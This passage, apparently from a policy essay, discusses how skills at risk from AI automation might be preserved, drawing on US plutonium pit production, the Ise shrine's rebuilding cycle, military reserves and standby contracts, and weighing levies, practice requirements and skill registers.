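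The law now requires the capacity to make 80 plutonium pits a year by 2030. In 2022 the commander of America's nuclear forces said that no amount of money would make up enough time to meet that date. Los Alamos completed the first pit for a new warhead in October 2024. The campaign group SRS Watch reports in *GAO* (2026) that a second plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, may not open until 2035.

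In 2023 GAO identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs for the whole effort. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) reports that the main building at Savannah River alone will now cost about $23.5 billion.

Lost skill explains only part of this, and nobody has measured how much. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) attributes overruns on the agency's large construction projects mostly to poor management by contractors, poor work by suppliers and rising prices. Keeping the small production line at Los Alamos open after 2012 would have preserved more know-how, but the country would still have needed new buildings to make 80 pits a year.

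The gap in production has done little harm to the existing weapons so far because plutonium pits last a long time. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) criticises the hurry to restart. It cites a 2006 conclusion by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that most pits would last at least 100 years. Today's pits are about 37 to 48 years old, so most should have more than fifty years left. JASON's latest study found no imminent risk from ageing, but still recommended restoring production in case problems appear later. The new warhead also requires new pits. Even so, a country with fifty years of stock can relearn a skill slowly, and no hospital or power grid has that much in reserve.

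### Rebuilding a shrine every twenty years

Carpenters have rebuilt the main buildings of the Ise shrine in Japan about every twenty years since 690, each time on an empty plot beside the old ones. Other craftspeople remake hundreds of kinds of sacred objects, including robes and swords. A carpenter can help as an apprentice at one rebuilding, take a senior role at the next and supervise a third, so beginners always work beside people who have done it before.

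The last rebuilding, in 2013, cost about ¥55 billion, or roughly $28 million a year over twenty years. The shrine paid for it from its own funds and donations. Civil wars interrupted the cycle for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Builders managed to restart it afterwards, though they probably changed some details.

Rebuilding the shrine at Ise preserves the whole craft, including tacit knowledge, because people do the real work from start to finish. The rebuilding continues because worshippers want a new shrine that looks like the old one. A power company would gain little from rebuilding its 1990 equipment, but every few years it could have a team of junior and senior engineers design a real substation without AI. The company needs new substations anyway, so it would pay only for the extra time and any mistakes that a later AI review missed.

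### Reserves and standby contracts

Armies keep many more soldiers available than they employ full-time. American reservists traditionally train for one weekend a month and two weeks a year, and have other jobs the rest of the time. The insurer that needed 500 people to replace its AI, but had kept only 50, could do something similar. At £60,000 each, employing another 450 people full-time would cost £27 million a year. Paying 450 former staff to practise for one day a month would cost about £1.35 million a year, plus the cost of keeping them available.

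A reserve like this works only if its members are available when the AI fails. If every insurer used the same AI and relied on the same retired staff, they would all need those staff at once, and there would be too few. Calling up a reservist who works as a nurse also takes a nurse away from a hospital.

Governments can also pay a company to keep a factory ready, but an idle factory gives its staff little practice. In 2012 the American government contracted Emergent BioSolutions to have a Baltimore plant ready to make vaccines in a pandemic. In 2021 workers there contaminated Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine with an ingredient from another company's vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses. Inspectors found that Emergent had not trained its staff properly, and the government ended the contract that November.

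Standby contracts work better when the buyer orders a little real production every year, or at least runs realistic tests. Britain's grid operator pays power stations to be ready for a black start, which means restarting the grid after a blackout. It recovers the cost through charges on the companies that use the network, so the companies the skill protects help pay for it.

### Measures for AI

The main proposals, unlike a cap on AI's accuracy, would not make AI worse. They differ mostly in who pays, and governments have hardly tried any of them to preserve skills threatened by AI.

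| Measure | Who pays | Adopted by a government by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Required practice without AI | Employers, and then their customers | None known for AI, though aviation regulators require some hand flying in training |
| A professional AI curriculum | Hospitals and trainees, mainly in time | None known |
| Saving suitable work for learners | Employers, through slower work | None known |
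| Training levies | Employers, through a charge on payroll | Yes, in Britain, France and Singapore among others, but for training in general |
| Public registers of critical skills | Taxpayers | Japan has one for traditional crafts; none known for skills at risk from AI |

A practice requirement would make experts do some of their work without AI, even when their employer was busy. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a rule. It requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but it doesn't require those people to practise the task without AI.

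A rule requiring practice without AI could easily become a formality. Staff might choose easy cases, or log the hours while using AI on their phones. Regulators also don't know how much practice to require, since skills fade at different rates. A better rule would set a minimum standard of unaided performance and let employers decide how much practice their staff need to meet it.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has an AI curriculum for doctors who use AI to examine the digestive tract. A curriculum can teach them how the software fails and when to overrule it. But the society can't force hospitals to follow it, and knowing about a danger may not be enough. It wasn't enough for the airline pilots who had trained for puzzling instrument readings. Endoscopists would gain more from a curriculum that required them to reach a set detection rate without AI before using it, and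 then retested them every year or two.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that when software divides tasks between people and AI agents, it should save suitable work for learners. It would track each junior's progress and give her tasks slightly beyond her current ability. An AI might provide a template at first and help less as she improved. The software would also occasionally give experts work that an AI could have done, to keep them in practice. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this would be slightly inefficient.

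They have not tested the idea, and it depends on measuring each person's skill correctly. A junior who secretly used AI would look more capable than she was and get work that was too hard for her. Managers might also switch the feature off before a deadline, so it is most likely to last in firms that already want to train people.

A training levy could help with the problem in Ide's model, where novices can't afford to pay experts to teach them. Every large employer pays into a fund and gets money back by training people, so a firm that trains nobody still shares the cost. Since 2017, British employers with a payroll above £3 million have paid a levy of 0.5% on the amount above that. But about a quarter fewer people started apprenticeships in England in the levy's first full year, and many employers spent the money on courses for existing staff. In 2026 the government stopped paying for most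 master's-level apprenticeships for people over 21.

British employers can't spend apprenticeship levy money on apprentices' wages. That is a serious weakness for skills threatened by AI, because the main costs of teaching them are the beginner's pay and the time of the senior colleague who corrects her work. A levy designed to preserve these skills would have to cover some of both, and pay out only when the beginner passed a test unaided.

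A public register would record how many people have recently practised each critical skill and how many are training in it. A government could use it to decide where to spend money, though the register alone would not keep anyone in practice. Japan already combines a register with funding by designating masters of traditional crafts and performing arts, popularly known as Living National Treasures, and giving each ¥2 million a year to help them practise their art and train successors.

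Registers go out of date quickly, and the people on them may not be available. In spring 2020, Britain temporarily restored the licences of thousands of doctors who had left the profession in the previous six years, but only a minority went back to work. A detailed list of the few people who can restart a grid would also be useful to an enemy, so the government might publish only the totals. Even so, a register would be the cheapest measure to start with, because the others cost much less if a government knows which skills are running short.
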